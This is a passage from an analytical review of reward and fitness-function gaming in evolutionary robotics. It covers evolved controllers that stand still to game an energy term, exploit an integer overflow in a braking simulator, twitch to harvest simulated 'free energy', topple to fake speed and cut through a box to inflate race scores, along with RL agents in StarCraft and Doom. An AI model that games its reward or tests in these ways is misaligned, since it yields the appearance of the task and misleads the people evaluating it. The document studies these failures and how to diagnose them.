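| Standing still | 5 | 200 | 0 | 0.040 |

A mutation that slows the robots from full speed to half speed raises their score by a third, but it also cuts by a third the distance they can search before they die. Further slowing has the same two effects, so a population can gradually evolve towards standing still while its chance of finding the charger shrinks.

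Finding the charger raises the score far more than standing still does, since one survivor adds 0.18. But an early controller rarely finds it, and must also stop there, because a robot gains nothing by driving across the station. Suppose a fast controller saves one robot in one trial out of ten. That trial scores about 0.21 and the other nine score 0.02 each, so the average is about 0.04, no better than standing still. For another task in the same paper, Gomes and colleagues combined the ten trials with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the worst results. If they did the same here, the fast controller would score only 0.022, and it would have to save a robot in six trials out of ten to beat a motionless swarm.

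The swarms with one robot parked on the charger were probably stuck for a similar reason. To save a second robot, the first has to leave the charger, let the second one charge, and return before its own battery runs out. If a controller evolves only the first of these steps, the swarm may lose its one surviving robot.

### A local optimum

Comparing the failed runs with the successful ones shows whether the search got stuck or gamed the score. Under the same formula, robots that share the charger score up to 0.98, motionless robots score 0.04, and a single robot that reliably occupies the charger scores a little over 0.2. The formula ranks these behaviours correctly, so both failures are local optima, as Gomes and colleagues describe them.

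No choice of weights would have made standing still the best solution. Suppose the energy term has weight w and survival has weight 1 − w. A motionless swarm then scores 0.4w. The best swarms kept their batteries about 80 per cent full on average, as the figure of 0.98 implies, so they would score 1 − 0.2w, which is higher for any w from 0 to 1. Even a formula that counted only energy would favour sharing, because robots get their energy from the charger.

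The energy term still misdirected the search. For a robot that has not found the charger, the easiest way to increase average energy is to stop moving. The motionless robots gamed the energy term, but their total score of 0.04 was low. The designer has to give the search a better way to find controllers that share. Gomes and colleagues used novelty search, which rewards controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones.

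Saving energy extended a robot's life once it had found the charger, though the same habit was fatal before then. In some successful swarms, robots charged, moved a short distance away and stood almost still until they needed to charge again.

It is unclear whether behaviour got worse during the stuck runs. Most starting populations would have contained one or two controllers with an occasional survivor, and selection for low energy use may have eliminated them. Gomes and colleagues do not report how the number of survivors changed during those runs, so divergence cannot be established.

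### An energy cost that multiplies the task score

In *Incorporating Energy Expenditure into Evolutionary Robotics Fitness Measures*, McHale and Husbands (2006) gave a simulated robot the task of catching a ball in its jaws. They scattered 24 balls in a ring around its starting point and left an empty lane ahead and behind, so it could not succeed by driving straight. Its sensors detected objects up to 100 units away and measured their distance. A 16-node network controlled its forward force and turning.

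In the control runs, the robot's score for each trial was based on how close a ball was at the end, as a fraction of sensor range. The score was zero with no ball in range, 0.5 with a ball halfway into range, and about 0.9 with a ball in the jaws, which ended the trial. Each controller's task score was its average over ten trials.

In the other runs, McHale and Husbands also estimated the energy the robot used. They added up every increase in the kinetic and potential energy of the simulated world, and converted the total, E, into an efficiency factor:

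ρ = 1 / (1 + e^((E − 600)/150)).

The fitness was the task score multiplied by ρ, a factor that fell as the robot's energy use, E, rose. The factor was 0.98 for a robot that used no energy, 0.5 when E was 600 and 0.12 when E was 900. McHale and Husbands chose the two constants in ρ by hand so that most random controllers would have a factor between 0.5 and 1, while a robot that always used maximum force would have one below 0.1.

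Over five runs of 80 generations, robots selected with and without the energy factor had very similar task scores, but those selected without it used nearly twice as much energy. McHale and Husbands conclude that the energy-saving robots performed at least as well as the controls. They base this on the averages of the five runs and report no statistical test for the comparison.

The control robots spun rapidly while spiralling outwards until they caught a ball. This was not gaming, because they did the required task, although the movement looks like the circling of the early Kheperas. They hardly used their sensors. They averaged 0.849 with the sensors disabled and 0.842 with them on, and their behaviour looked the same.

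McHale and Husbands argue that penalising energy use favours controllers that use their sensors, because blind spinning then lowers the score. They tested this in a second set of runs with 18 balls. In these runs, robots with working sensors turned less when a ball was in view.

| Energy cost | Sensors | Task score | Task score per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Yes | Off | 0.69 | 2.36 |
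| Yes | On | 0.89 | 6.03 |

For blind robots, which had no way to find a ball using less energy, the energy penalty lowered the task score from 0.77 to 0.69. The score of 0.89 fits the argument about sensors, but McHale and Husbands do not report a run with sensors on and no energy penalty, so the sensors alone may explain the improvement.

### What early controllers can earn

McHale and Husbands scored progress towards the ball directly, so a controller could score points without catching one. A robot that got halfway to a ball in every trial had a task score of 0.5. Gomes and colleagues scored survival, the result they wanted from sharing. Their formula gave no credit for approaching the charger or for leaving it to another robot. Nearly all their early controllers got nothing from the survival term, so differences in energy use decided which ones reproduced.

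Multiplying the terms also removed the reward for idleness in the ball task. A robot that stays at its starting point has an empty lane in front of it, so its task score should be close to zero, and a good efficiency factor can't raise it. But the same method would have failed in the swarm task, because multiplying survivors by average energy would have given about 99 per cent of random controllers a score of exactly zero, which is the problem the energy term was meant to solve.

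Multiplying the task score by an efficiency factor can still give a higher score to a robot that does less of the task. A robot that gets halfway to the ball with almost no effort scores 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, while one that catches every ball but has an efficiency factor of 0.5 scores 0.45.

The two experiments also differ in their networks, the number of robots and whether energy can be replenished, so the comparison does not prove that partial credit caused the different results. A more direct test would repeat the swarm task with some credit for being near the charger. Robots might game this additional proxy by hovering around the charger instead of exploring, as Godzik and colleagues' robots did.

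### Choosing the weight

When a designer subtracts an energy penalty from the task score, the result depends heavily on the weight given to that penalty. In this invented example, a robot's score is T − wE, where T is the fraction of the task it completes, E is the fraction of its energy it uses and w is the weight on energy. A motionless robot has T = 0 and E = 0, a clumsy one has T = 0.2 and E = 0.8, and a skilled one has T = 0.9 and E = 0.6.

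| Weight w | Standing still | Clumsy attempt | Skilled performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.40 | −0.30 |

The clumsy robot outscores a motionless one only if w is below 0.25, and the skilled robot does so only if w is below 1.5. Between those values, the skilled robot still scores highest, but a search that begins with clumsy robots is likely to settle on standing still, which is a local optimum. Above 1.5, the motionless robot scores highest of the three and is gaming the formula. An observer would see a robot standing still in both cases.

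An example from reinforcement learning, which usually improves one controller by trial and error instead of breeding a population, shows how much the weight on energy can matter. In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) rewarded a four-legged robot for matching a commanded speed and for using little energy per distance moved. A weight of 1.0 worked in all their experiments, but at 1.5 the simulated robot stopped moving when the commanded speed was above 1.9 m/s.

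Adding the energy penalty only after the robot has learned the task can avoid the early trap. Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, did this with a two-wheeled robot that uses propellers to help it climb steps. Starting from one controller that could already climb, they continued training with different energy weights. The robot cleared a 6 cm step in 52.6 per cent of simulated trials with a weight of zero, 39.8 per cent with a weight of 4 and 11.8 per cent with a weight of 8.

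Li and colleagues compared energy use only between trials with the same number of steps climbed, because a robot that climbs less would otherwise look more efficient. In trials where the robot climbed exactly one step, average energy use fell from 740 joules when energy saving had a weight of zero in the score to 505 joules at a weight of 8. The controller trained at a weight of 8 was therefore the most efficient by this measure, although it usually failed. The highest weight probably made climbing score worse than staying at the bottom, but this cannot be confirmed because they trained only once at each weight and do not report the total rewards.

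Designers often avoid such failures by keeping the energy weight small. *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, observes that these small penalties do little to reduce excessive joint torque and that the weights are hard to tune because they have no clear physical meaning.

In *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021) evolved bodies as well as controllers. They treated speed and remaining battery charge as separate objectives, so they did not have to choose a weight. Their method favours robots that no other robot beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. Some of the surviving robots were made entirely of rigid bricks, with no joints, and could not move. They remained among the best trade-offs because no robot could beat them on battery charge. Across ten runs, only 9 robots in the final generations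 exceeded 7 cm/s, compared with 91 when speed was the only objective.

Evolution can favour standing still even when the score has no energy term. In *Environmental regulation using Plasticoding for the evolution of robots* (2020), robots had to climb a slope, and in preliminary tests staying put was a safe alternative to falling. The researchers gave robots with zero speed a score of −0.1 and divided negative speeds by 10, so that a robot that slid back a little while climbing could outscore one that never moved.

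## Simulated landings, jumps and laps that scored well and failed

The swarm robots that stood still until their batteries ran out scored 0.04, so their failure was obvious from the results. In the simulated experiments below, the controllers that failed were among the highest scorers. Most of the accounts come from a paper by Lehman and colleagues, who include three of the researchers involved: Robert Feldt, Karl Sims and Peter Krčah.

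### A braking force recorded as zero

Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved programs to brake aircraft as they land. The programs control a brake instead of a robot, but the method is the same. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the braking force on the drums.

In the task described by Feldt (1998) in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, the program chooses a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable, based on the length already rolled out and the drum's rotation speed. It has to handle aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. It should stop each one at about 275 metres and must stop it before 335 metres. The cable force may not exceed 360 kilonewtons (kN), the pilot may not experience more than 2.8 g, and the force on the hook has to stay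 within what the airframe can bear. The fitness function added up penalties for breaking these limits.

Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop controllers for braking aircraft in simulated landings. He expected a long search, but almost at once it produced controllers that braked even heavy bombers nearly perfectly. He could find no bug in the algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were producing enormous forces, some of them too large for the computer to store, which made the stored value roll over to zero. Zero force counted as no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so these controllers received a perfect score.

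Values roll over like this when a program stores whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits can represent 0 to 255. The computer keeps only the remainder after division by 256, so adding 1 to 255 gives 0. In this invented example, a simulator stores the cable force in eight bits, in units of 10 kN.

| True force (kN) | In units of 10 kN | Number stored | Force recorded (kN) | Within the 360 kN limit? |
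|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 200 | Yes |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 400 | No |
| 2,550 | 255 | 255 | 2,550 | No |
| 2,560 | 256 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2,700 | 270 | 14 | 140 | Yes |
| 3,000 | 300 | 44 | 440 | No |

A force of 2,560 kN would slow a 10-tonne aircraft at about 26 g, yet the simulator records no force. A search that increased the braking in small steps would have trouble reaching this point, because it would score poorly at every force from 360 to 2,550 kN. Random programs, however, can produce huge numbers in the first generation, which may be why the exploit appeared so early. The controllers therefore probably never went through a period of good braking before they found the exploit.

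Two details don't quite fit. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, normally overflow to infinity, whereas whole numbers roll over. Also, an aircraft with no force on it would never stop, and Feldt's 1998 formula penalises that. The false zero may have affected only the stress figures and not the aircraft's simulated motion, or the 1997 formula may have been different. The first explanation fits better with Lehman and colleagues' account, which places the fault in the force calculation for the moment when the hook attaches to the cable.

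They do not say how Feldt fixed the overflow. The obvious repairs would be to store the force in a format with enough range, or to give the worst score to any trial in which a number overflows. In the 1998 work, Feldt tested his finished controllers on 10,000 simulated landings, but such a test in the faulty simulator would only have produced more false zeros. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, warns that the software that evaluates the programs has to be free of errors, because it is a "single point of failure" for all of them.

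### Free energy from simulated physics

In 1994, Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the neural networks that moved them. When he selected creatures for swimming, some twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Lehman and colleagues trace this to the Euler method, which the simulator used to calculate motion. The method divides time into short steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary movements, but errors could accumulate during fast ones and supply what they call "free energy".

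A weight bouncing on a spring, a standard textbook case, shows why faster movements gain more. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, ω how fast it oscillates (in radians per second) and h the length of a time step. At each step, the Euler method calculates

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x.

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², which stays constant for a real spring without friction. If we put the new values into this expression and multiply out, the terms containing xv cancel, leaving

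new energy = (1 + h²ω²) × old energy.

The simulated weight therefore gains energy at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that bounces about once every three seconds (ω = 2) gains 0.04 per cent per step, or about 4 per cent in a second. One that bounces about three times a second (ω = 20) gains 4 per cent per step, which multiplies its energy by about 50 in a second. These figures do not apply directly to Sims's creatures, because they moved through water, which slowed them down. But a simulator with this kind of error can be accurate enough for slow strokes and still reward fast twitching.

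Sims's jumping creatures evolved to exploit a different fault, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. After the physics faults were patched, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed physical laws.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on ground contact and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

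Controllers can also exploit simulators learned from data. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom, then evolved a small controller inside the imitation. In some early trials, the controller moved in a way that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing at it. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller will fail in the real game because it relies on situations that the imitation gets wrong.

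### Falls that counted as speed and height

Sims also got unwanted results that were not caused by flaws in the simulated physics. He scored land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, they became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel farther.

Toppling was an easy way to score because it required no joint movement, whereas early creatures with limbs would first have had to coordinate them. When a rigid tower of height H topples, its middle moves sideways by about H/2. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of about H/20 per second, so a tower twice as tall scores roughly twice as much.

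To stop this, Sims gave each creature time to fall or settle at the start of the trial and rewarded only the movement that came afterwards, so a creature could no longer use energy from its height while it was being scored.

Krčah later bred creatures to jump as high as possible, using a different simulator. His first fitness function was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached during the trial. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

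For the next set of experiments, Krčah therefore took the block that was closest to the ground at the start and scored the greatest height it reached. A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure. Some extremely tall creatures improved their measured jump height nearly tenfold, but watching them showed that they did not jump. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot, which was the block being measured, off the ground, then fell head first and turned over, so that the foot swung high into the air.

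The figures below compare the two measures for idealised bodies. The proper jumper's height and jump come from the experiment, and the other figures are calculated. The second and third bodies are invented.

| Creature | Height jumped (cm) | First measure: centre of gravity (cm) | Second measure: lowest starting block (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 7 | 14.5 | 7 |
| 100 cm tower, stands still | 0 | 50 | 0 |
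| 70 cm pole with a heavy head, somersaults | 0 | about 60 | about 70 |

On the first measure, any evenly built tower more than 29 cm tall scores higher than the proper jumper. If the simulator allowed bodies of that size, as the towers suggest, the runs that produced jumpers had not found the highest-scoring solution, and Krčah got the behaviour he wanted in those runs partly because the search had missed this loophole.

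The second measure stopped rewarding creatures for standing still but still rewarded them for being tall, because a longer pole lifts the foot higher. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether or how Krčah fixed the measure. He could have scored how far the lowest part of the body rose, whichever part that was at each moment. The somersault would then earn nothing while the head was on the ground, but a tall creature might still have earned something by quickly pulling up its legs.

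### Race progress from inside the box

Togelius and Lucas report scores for many runs in *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*. They simulated a radio-controlled toy car on a track around a central box, with five aim points spread along it. A car had 500 time steps and scored one point for each aim point it reached in counter-clockwise order, plus a fraction for its progress towards the next, so a full lap was worth 5 points. Each run had a population of 100 and usually lasted 100 generations.

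Togelius and Lucas compared several kinds of controller, three of which matter here. One was a neural network that received only the elapsed time. Another, which they call Newtonian, received the car's position, velocity, speed and orientation, much as an overhead camera might supply them. The third received the car's speed, readings from three wall sensors and the direction of the next aim point. They evolved each kind both with a fixed starting position and with random ones. The scores are averages of the best controllers from ten runs.

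| Controller's information | Score, fixed start | Score, random starts | Typical driving with a fixed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 2.72 | 0.17 | Bounced off walls for a little more than half a lap |
| Newtonian | 2.94 | 1.84 | Drove fast with sensible turns, then got stuck on a wall |
| Sensors | 13.59 | 12.40 | Drove laps at close to full speed |

With a fixed start, most Newtonian runs ended with a score of about 3, or three fifths of a lap. At least one reached more than 6, which should have meant more than a full lap. But none of these controllers drove the car properly around the track. The fittest one drove into the box in the middle, where it could get close enough to the aim points on the left side of the track to raise its score without going around the box's left wall.

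Anyone choosing the best Newtonian controller by score would have picked this one. If its run, which scored above 6, was one of the ten in the table, it also distorts the average, because the other nine averaged no more than 2.6. Some of those nine scores may be inflated too, because Togelius and Lucas say that Newtonian controllers exploited weak spots in the fitness function several times.

Across all the controllers, though, good driving scored highest. The best sensor-based controller scored 16.04. Ten conference delegates also drove the simulated car by keyboard; their best scores averaged 11.86, and the highest was 15.97. The formula therefore ranked proper driving well above the exploit. The Newtonian search failed to find proper driving, and the exploit was the highest-scoring behaviour that it did find.

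The sensor-based cars are an imperfect reference because their controllers had different information. Togelius and Lucas suggest that walls make it very hard to work out the right steering command from a car's position on a map, so it is unclear whether a small Newtonian network could have driven a full lap. If it couldn't, a longer search with the same network would have favoured cars that exploited the box better.

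With random starting positions, the average for the cars that received only the elapsed time fell almost to zero, because they had depended on hitting the walls at exactly the right angle and speed. But a car that got into the box from a random start could still collect the same undeserved progress.

Togelius and Lucas do not report a fix, saying only that the weak spots "must be rectified". One possible fix would be to draw a line across the full width of the track at each aim point and count the point only when the car crosses it. Togelius and Lucas also note that there was no objective measure of driving quality. They knew the car in the box was not racing because they had looked at where it went.

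### Faults in the simulator and faults in the formula

The simulator is at fault if the same behaviour would no longer score well if the simulated physics were perfect. Otherwise, the formula or the rules of the trial reward the wrong thing.

| Exploit | Would it score with perfect physics? | Where the fault lies | Reported repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldt: enormous braking force | No | Simulator | None described |
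| Sims: fast twitching and colliding corners | No | Simulator | Physics code patched |
| Sims: tall creatures falling over | Yes | Scoring period | Time to settle before scoring |
| Krčah: motionless tower | Yes | Formula | Measured the lowest starting block |
| Krčah: somersaulting pole | Yes | Formula | None described |
| Togelius and Lucas: car in the box | Yes | Formula | None described |

A trial on hardware would expose the twitching swimmers, because their speed comes from differences between simulated and real physics (the reality gap). The falling creatures would still pass, since a real tower also moves sideways when it falls.

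When hardware is unavailable, rerunning the finished controller with a shorter time step is an easy way to check for errors like the one in Sims's water. In the spring example, halving the step to 0.005 seconds cuts the fast weight's energy after one second from about 50 times the original to about 7 times. A real spring would show no such change. If a robot's score collapses at the shorter step, the robot was probably relying on the simulation's imprecision. This check would not have revealed a scoring rule that counts aim points through a wall.

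Dharna and colleagues also divide exploits into those that use a flawed reward and those that use a flawed environment, but they call the line between the two "fuzzy". In one example, reinforcement learning agents trained to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II learned to leave the area in which they had control. The game's built-in program then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary rules, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a flaw in the environment. They say it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

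This makes the diagnosis depend on which repair the programmers chose. Asking about perfect physics avoids that problem for most robot experiments, but Feldt's case is still hard to classify. The overflow was in the simulator's code, but if it corrupted only the stress figures, the simulated aircraft moved correctly and the error was in a number used for scoring.

### What collected anecdotes can show

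The two collections are good evidence that such exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues, whose paper appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2020, obtained accounts from the people who ran the experiments and describe the result as fact-checked. Some small details still differ from the original papers. For example, they describe Feldt's aircraft landing on a carrier, but Feldt describes a runway in both of his 1998 papers. The difference doesn't affect the overflow, but it is a reason to check details against the originals where possible.

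The collections cannot show how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a self-described "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended, and researchers had no reason to submit them. If 300 experiments had produced a memorable exploit, the call could have drawn the same 90 submissions whether the field had run 1,000 experiments or 100,000, but the exploit rate would have been 30 per cent or 0.3 per cent respectively.

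Selection also makes exploits look rarer than they are, because researchers often leave their failed fitness functions out of their papers. Some exploits must also go unnoticed. Krčah's tenfold jump looked suspicious, but an exploit that improved the score by 10 per cent might have looked like progress. The number of reported exploits is therefore a minimum for how many occurred, but it doesn't show what share of experiments they affected.

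Not all 32 stories in the collection are about gaming. Some describe valid solutions that were better than the researchers had expected, and others describe cases that resemble biological evolution. But Lehman and colleagues say that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises them. This claim only compares kinds of surprise, so it could be true even if surprises were rare.

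Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. They concentrated on surprises that arose during other research and mostly left out tests staged to see whether an AI system would misbehave. This makes the anecdotes more relevant to ordinary experiments, but the number of experiments without surprises is still unknown. Most of the new material concerns reinforcement learning and language models, so it adds only a little about evolved robot controllers.

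They nevertheless argue that creativity and "even mischief, are the rule and not the exception" for AI agents, citing similar exploits found by different methods. A simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning slid along on its hips with almost no foot contact, much as an evolved six-legged robot had walked upside down on its elbows. The resemblance suggests that this kind of solution is not unique to evolution, but two examples are too few to show that it is the rule.

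The six-legged robot is also a poor example of proxy gaming. Its designers had asked for the fastest gait at every possible level of foot contact, including none, and the search found a gait with no foot contact. Lehman and colleagues classed it as an unexpected but valid solution. The two collections are not independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both, and the later one uses Sims's falling creatures as further evidence.

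To estimate how often exploits occur, researchers would have to choose a set of experiments before knowing the results, then examine the behaviour in every run. Some individual papers come closer to this than the collections do. Godzik and colleagues, for instance, reported that half of their runs with symbolic networks produced the back-and-forth trick. This figure applies to one task, one formula and one kind of controller, but it takes into account the runs in which nothing went wrong.

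Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. A survey would reach people who had no good story to send in, but it would still depend on what they remember and whether they watched what their robots did.

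## A switching task on which evolved controllers outscored the correct solution

Togelius and Lucas could not say what score a proper lap would have earned with their box-driving car's inputs. In *Sooner than Expected*, Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016) chose a task simple enough to solve in a few lines of code, which gave them an exact reference score. They then tried a series of fitness functions and reported each failure. No run that started from random controllers produced the intended behaviour, and under one function the evolved controllers scored well above the correct solution.

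### The task and its solution

The task is called Wankelmut, a German word for fickleness. A simulated agent moves along a row of N cells, at most one cell per time step. Each cell has a quality, which could stand for height, light or temperature, and which rises from one end of the row to the other:

q(i) = erf(4(i − N/2)/N).

The Gauss error function, erf, rises in an S-shaped curve from nearly −1 to nearly +1. The first cell has a quality of −0.995, the middle cell 0 and the last cell almost 0.995.

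The agent should climb until it reaches an upper threshold, turn round, descend to a lower threshold, and repeat until time runs out. Its two sensors read the quality of the cells to its left and right. At the end of the row, the outer sensor reads the agent's own cell instead. The simulator has no physics, so the exploits that Sims found in his simulated water could not occur here.

A correct controller needs one bit of memory, s, which is +1 for climbing and −1 for descending. At every step it does two things:

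- It moves towards the higher sensor reading if s is +1 and towards the lower one if s is −1.
- It reverses the sign of s if the average of the two readings, multiplied by s, is greater than 0.95.

An agent that followed the listing in Schmickl and colleagues exactly as printed would never descend. The listing multiplies by s when comparing the sensors and again when setting the direction, so in the descending state the two minus signs cancel and the agent keeps climbing. The error is presumably only in the printed version, because a network that did switch back and forth later reached the score they give as the maximum.

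They also hand-built two neural networks that solve the task, to make sure that the networks they planned to evolve could represent a solution. One has separate parts for climbing, descending and switching. The other has a climbing part and a switch that reverses its output.

### The score and the search

The fitness function combines three rewards with adjustable weights a, b and c:

F = a × n + b × Σ q(t)s(t) + c × q(T)s(T).

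The first reward is n, the number of correct switches between climbing and descending. The second adds the quality of the agent's cell at every step when the agent should be climbing and subtracts it at every step when the agent should be descending. The third applies the same rule to only the final step, T.

Schmickl and colleagues evolved two kinds of network, each with 11 neurons. The simple artificial neural network (ANN) had three hidden layers, and feedback connections in the middle layer could hold a memory. Its genome consisted of 41 weights. In the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), any neuron could connect to any other, and each neuron's activity changed gradually at its own rate. Its genome consisted of 143 numbers. A CTRNN can produce a rhythm even when its inputs don't change.

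Schmickl and colleagues ran each setting 30 times. Each run had a population of 150 and lasted 300 generations, and each trial lasted 250 steps. A controller's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its score, the best controller always survived, and offspring came from mutation alone.

### One repair after another

The first function counted only switches (a = 1, b = c = 0), and the gradient always rose in the same direction. Both kinds of network soon scored very high. But when the researchers flipped the gradient in a post-evaluation, the best controllers set off the wrong way and stopped oscillating after a while. They had evolved a more or less fixed trajectory that suited one gradient. Their paths changed slightly in the flipped gradient, so the sensors had some influence, though not in the way the researchers wanted.

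To stop this, Schmickl and colleagues tested every controller twice, once with each direction of the gradient. They first used the average of the two scores, then the lower one, the worst-trial scoring that Wahde suggests. Scoring became harder, but the controllers still did not evolve to switch in response to their sensors. The researchers kept the lower-score rule from then on.

Next they suspected that the function gave too little credit for partial progress, since a controller that set off in the right direction but never reached a threshold scored nothing. They therefore switched to the cumulative reward alone (b = 1, a = c = 0), so that every step in the right direction would add to the score. Both kinds of network then scored significantly more than the hand-coded solution. The agents moved to just short of the threshold and stayed there for the rest of the trial, which Schmickl and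 colleagues call a "cheap trick". The ANNs did this more effectively than the CTRNNs.

The third function was meant to remove the reward for waiting while keeping some credit for progress. It gave 100 points per switch and up to 0.01 for the final position (a = 100, b = 0, c = 0.01). The waiting stopped, but the highest scores went to CTRNNs that zigzagged quickly across the whole row regardless of their sensor readings. In one of the two gradients, they started in the wrong direction. The best ANN started correctly in both gradients and made the first switch, but never completed the cycle.

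A fourth function awarded 100 points per switch plus a hundredth of the cumulative reward (a = 100, b = 0.01, c = 0), and produced almost the same results. The researchers then kept this function and cut the trial from 250 steps to 56, hoping to favour controllers that responded to their sensors. The CTRNNs still oscillated fast. In one gradient, the best ANN oscillated after a wrong start. In the other, it moved slowly towards the threshold and did not switch back.

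The controllers from the short trials were tested in a new landscape, with the highest quality in the middle and the lowest at both ends. A correct controller should go back and forth between its starting end and the middle. Some did so from one end, but none did so from both.

### Why waiting beats switching

The cumulative reward could not have worked, because the quality curve is symmetrical. Cells equally far above and below the middle have qualities of equal size and opposite sign, so when an agent climbs from the lower threshold to the upper one, the negative readings cancel the positive ones. On the way down, the function reverses every sign, and the sum is again about zero. An agent that performs the task better therefore spends more of its time on trips that add almost nothing to its reward.

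An agent that stops just below the upper threshold is still supposed to be climbing, so it keeps earning the quality of its cell. With a threshold of 0.95, it earns nearly 0.95 per step, and no behaviour can earn much more. Once it crosses the threshold, it is supposed to be descending, and high quality counts against it until it has passed the middle.

The derivation depends on the thresholds, and their published values are slightly inconsistent. The code compares the sensor average with 0.95 in one state and −0.95 in the other, which gives the symmetry used above. A comment in the same code puts the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.95. If these are fractions of the range from −1 to +1, the thresholds are −0.9 and 0.9, which are still symmetrical. If the lower threshold is instead a quality of 0.05, a climb adds to the score and the following descent subtracts about as much, so the total for a full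 cycle is still close to zero. Waiting therefore scores higher under all three interpretations.

Schmickl and colleagues do not state how many cells they used. The table below assumes a row of 20 cells, thresholds of ±0.95 and a start in the middle. The upper threshold is at cell 17, which has a quality of 0.952, and the agent that waits does so at cell 16, which has a quality of 0.910. Where the two gradients give different scores, the table shows the lower one.

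| Behaviour over 250 steps | Switches only | Cumulative only | Switches and final position | Switches and cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct switching | 18 | 17 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Waiting one cell below the upper threshold | 0 | 226 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Climbing to the top and staying there | 1 | −236 | 100 | 98 |
| Sweeping back and forth, ignoring the sensors | 17 | 8 | 1,700 | 1,700 |

The agent that waits earns 3.75 points over the six steps it takes to reach cell 16, then 0.910 points on each of the remaining 244 steps. The correct agent gets its 17 points almost entirely from the steps on which it reaches a threshold, which count here as part of the trip just completed. If those steps counted towards the next trip, its score would be −17. An agent that could not stand still would have to move back and forth between cells 15 and 16, but it would still earn 218 points.

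These figures are consistent with the finding that evolved controllers beat the hand-coded optimum. They also explain why the controllers stopped short of the threshold instead of settling at the top of the gradient, since a simple climber has by far the worst score in that column. The error in the printed listing does not affect the conclusion. An agent that followed the listing literally would score −236, but the comparison with waiting holds for a reference that switches correctly.

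The search found a trick that scored close to the maximum possible, far above the correct behaviour. Schmickl and colleagues describe this trick as a local optimum, but their own reference rules that out. More generations or a larger population could only have produced agents that waited more efficiently.

One alternative would be to reward the change in quality at each step instead of the quality itself, again with the sign reversed for descending. A controller would then earn about 1.9 points for a full trip between thresholds in either direction and nothing for waiting. Nobody has reported trying this on the Wankelmut task, and it would not have dealt with the blind sweeping described below.

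### Why counting switches was not enough

In the three functions that counted switches, the correct controller has the highest score in the table, but an agent that sweeps between the thresholds without using its sensors comes very close. A sweep in one direction is a climb in one gradient and a descent in the other, so the same movement makes correct switches in both. The agent falls behind only if it sets off the wrong way. It then reaches the lower end after 7 steps, which doesn't count, and makes its first correct switch at step 21 instead of step 7. After that it switches at the same rate as the correct controller, so over 250 steps it misses one switch out of 18.

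Testing in both gradients was therefore a much weaker fix than it looks. It exposed controllers whose movement worked in only one direction, but it lowered the score of a well-timed blind sweep by less than 6 per cent.

Shortening the trial made more difference. In 56 steps on the same row, the correct controller makes 4 switches and the blind one makes 3, or 25 per cent fewer. A trial of 20 steps would leave the blind controller with no correct switch in one of the gradients, but it would end before the correct controller had to turn a second time, so it could not select for repeated switching.

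Adding the new landscape, which peaks in the middle, to the score would not have helped much either. An agent that sweeps the whole row passes the peak, reaches the low quality at the far end, and passes the peak again on its way back, so it makes about as many correct switches as an agent that stays in one half. The researchers could distinguish the two behaviours because they looked at the agents' paths.

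Blind sweeping also competes with the early stages of the intended behaviour. An agent that has evolved only to climb makes one switch in each gradient. A sweeper that takes twice as long as necessary for each crossing makes about eight, so it would have eight times the climber's chance of becoming a parent. CTRNNs can easily produce rhythms, so it is not surprising that these networks evolved to oscillate.

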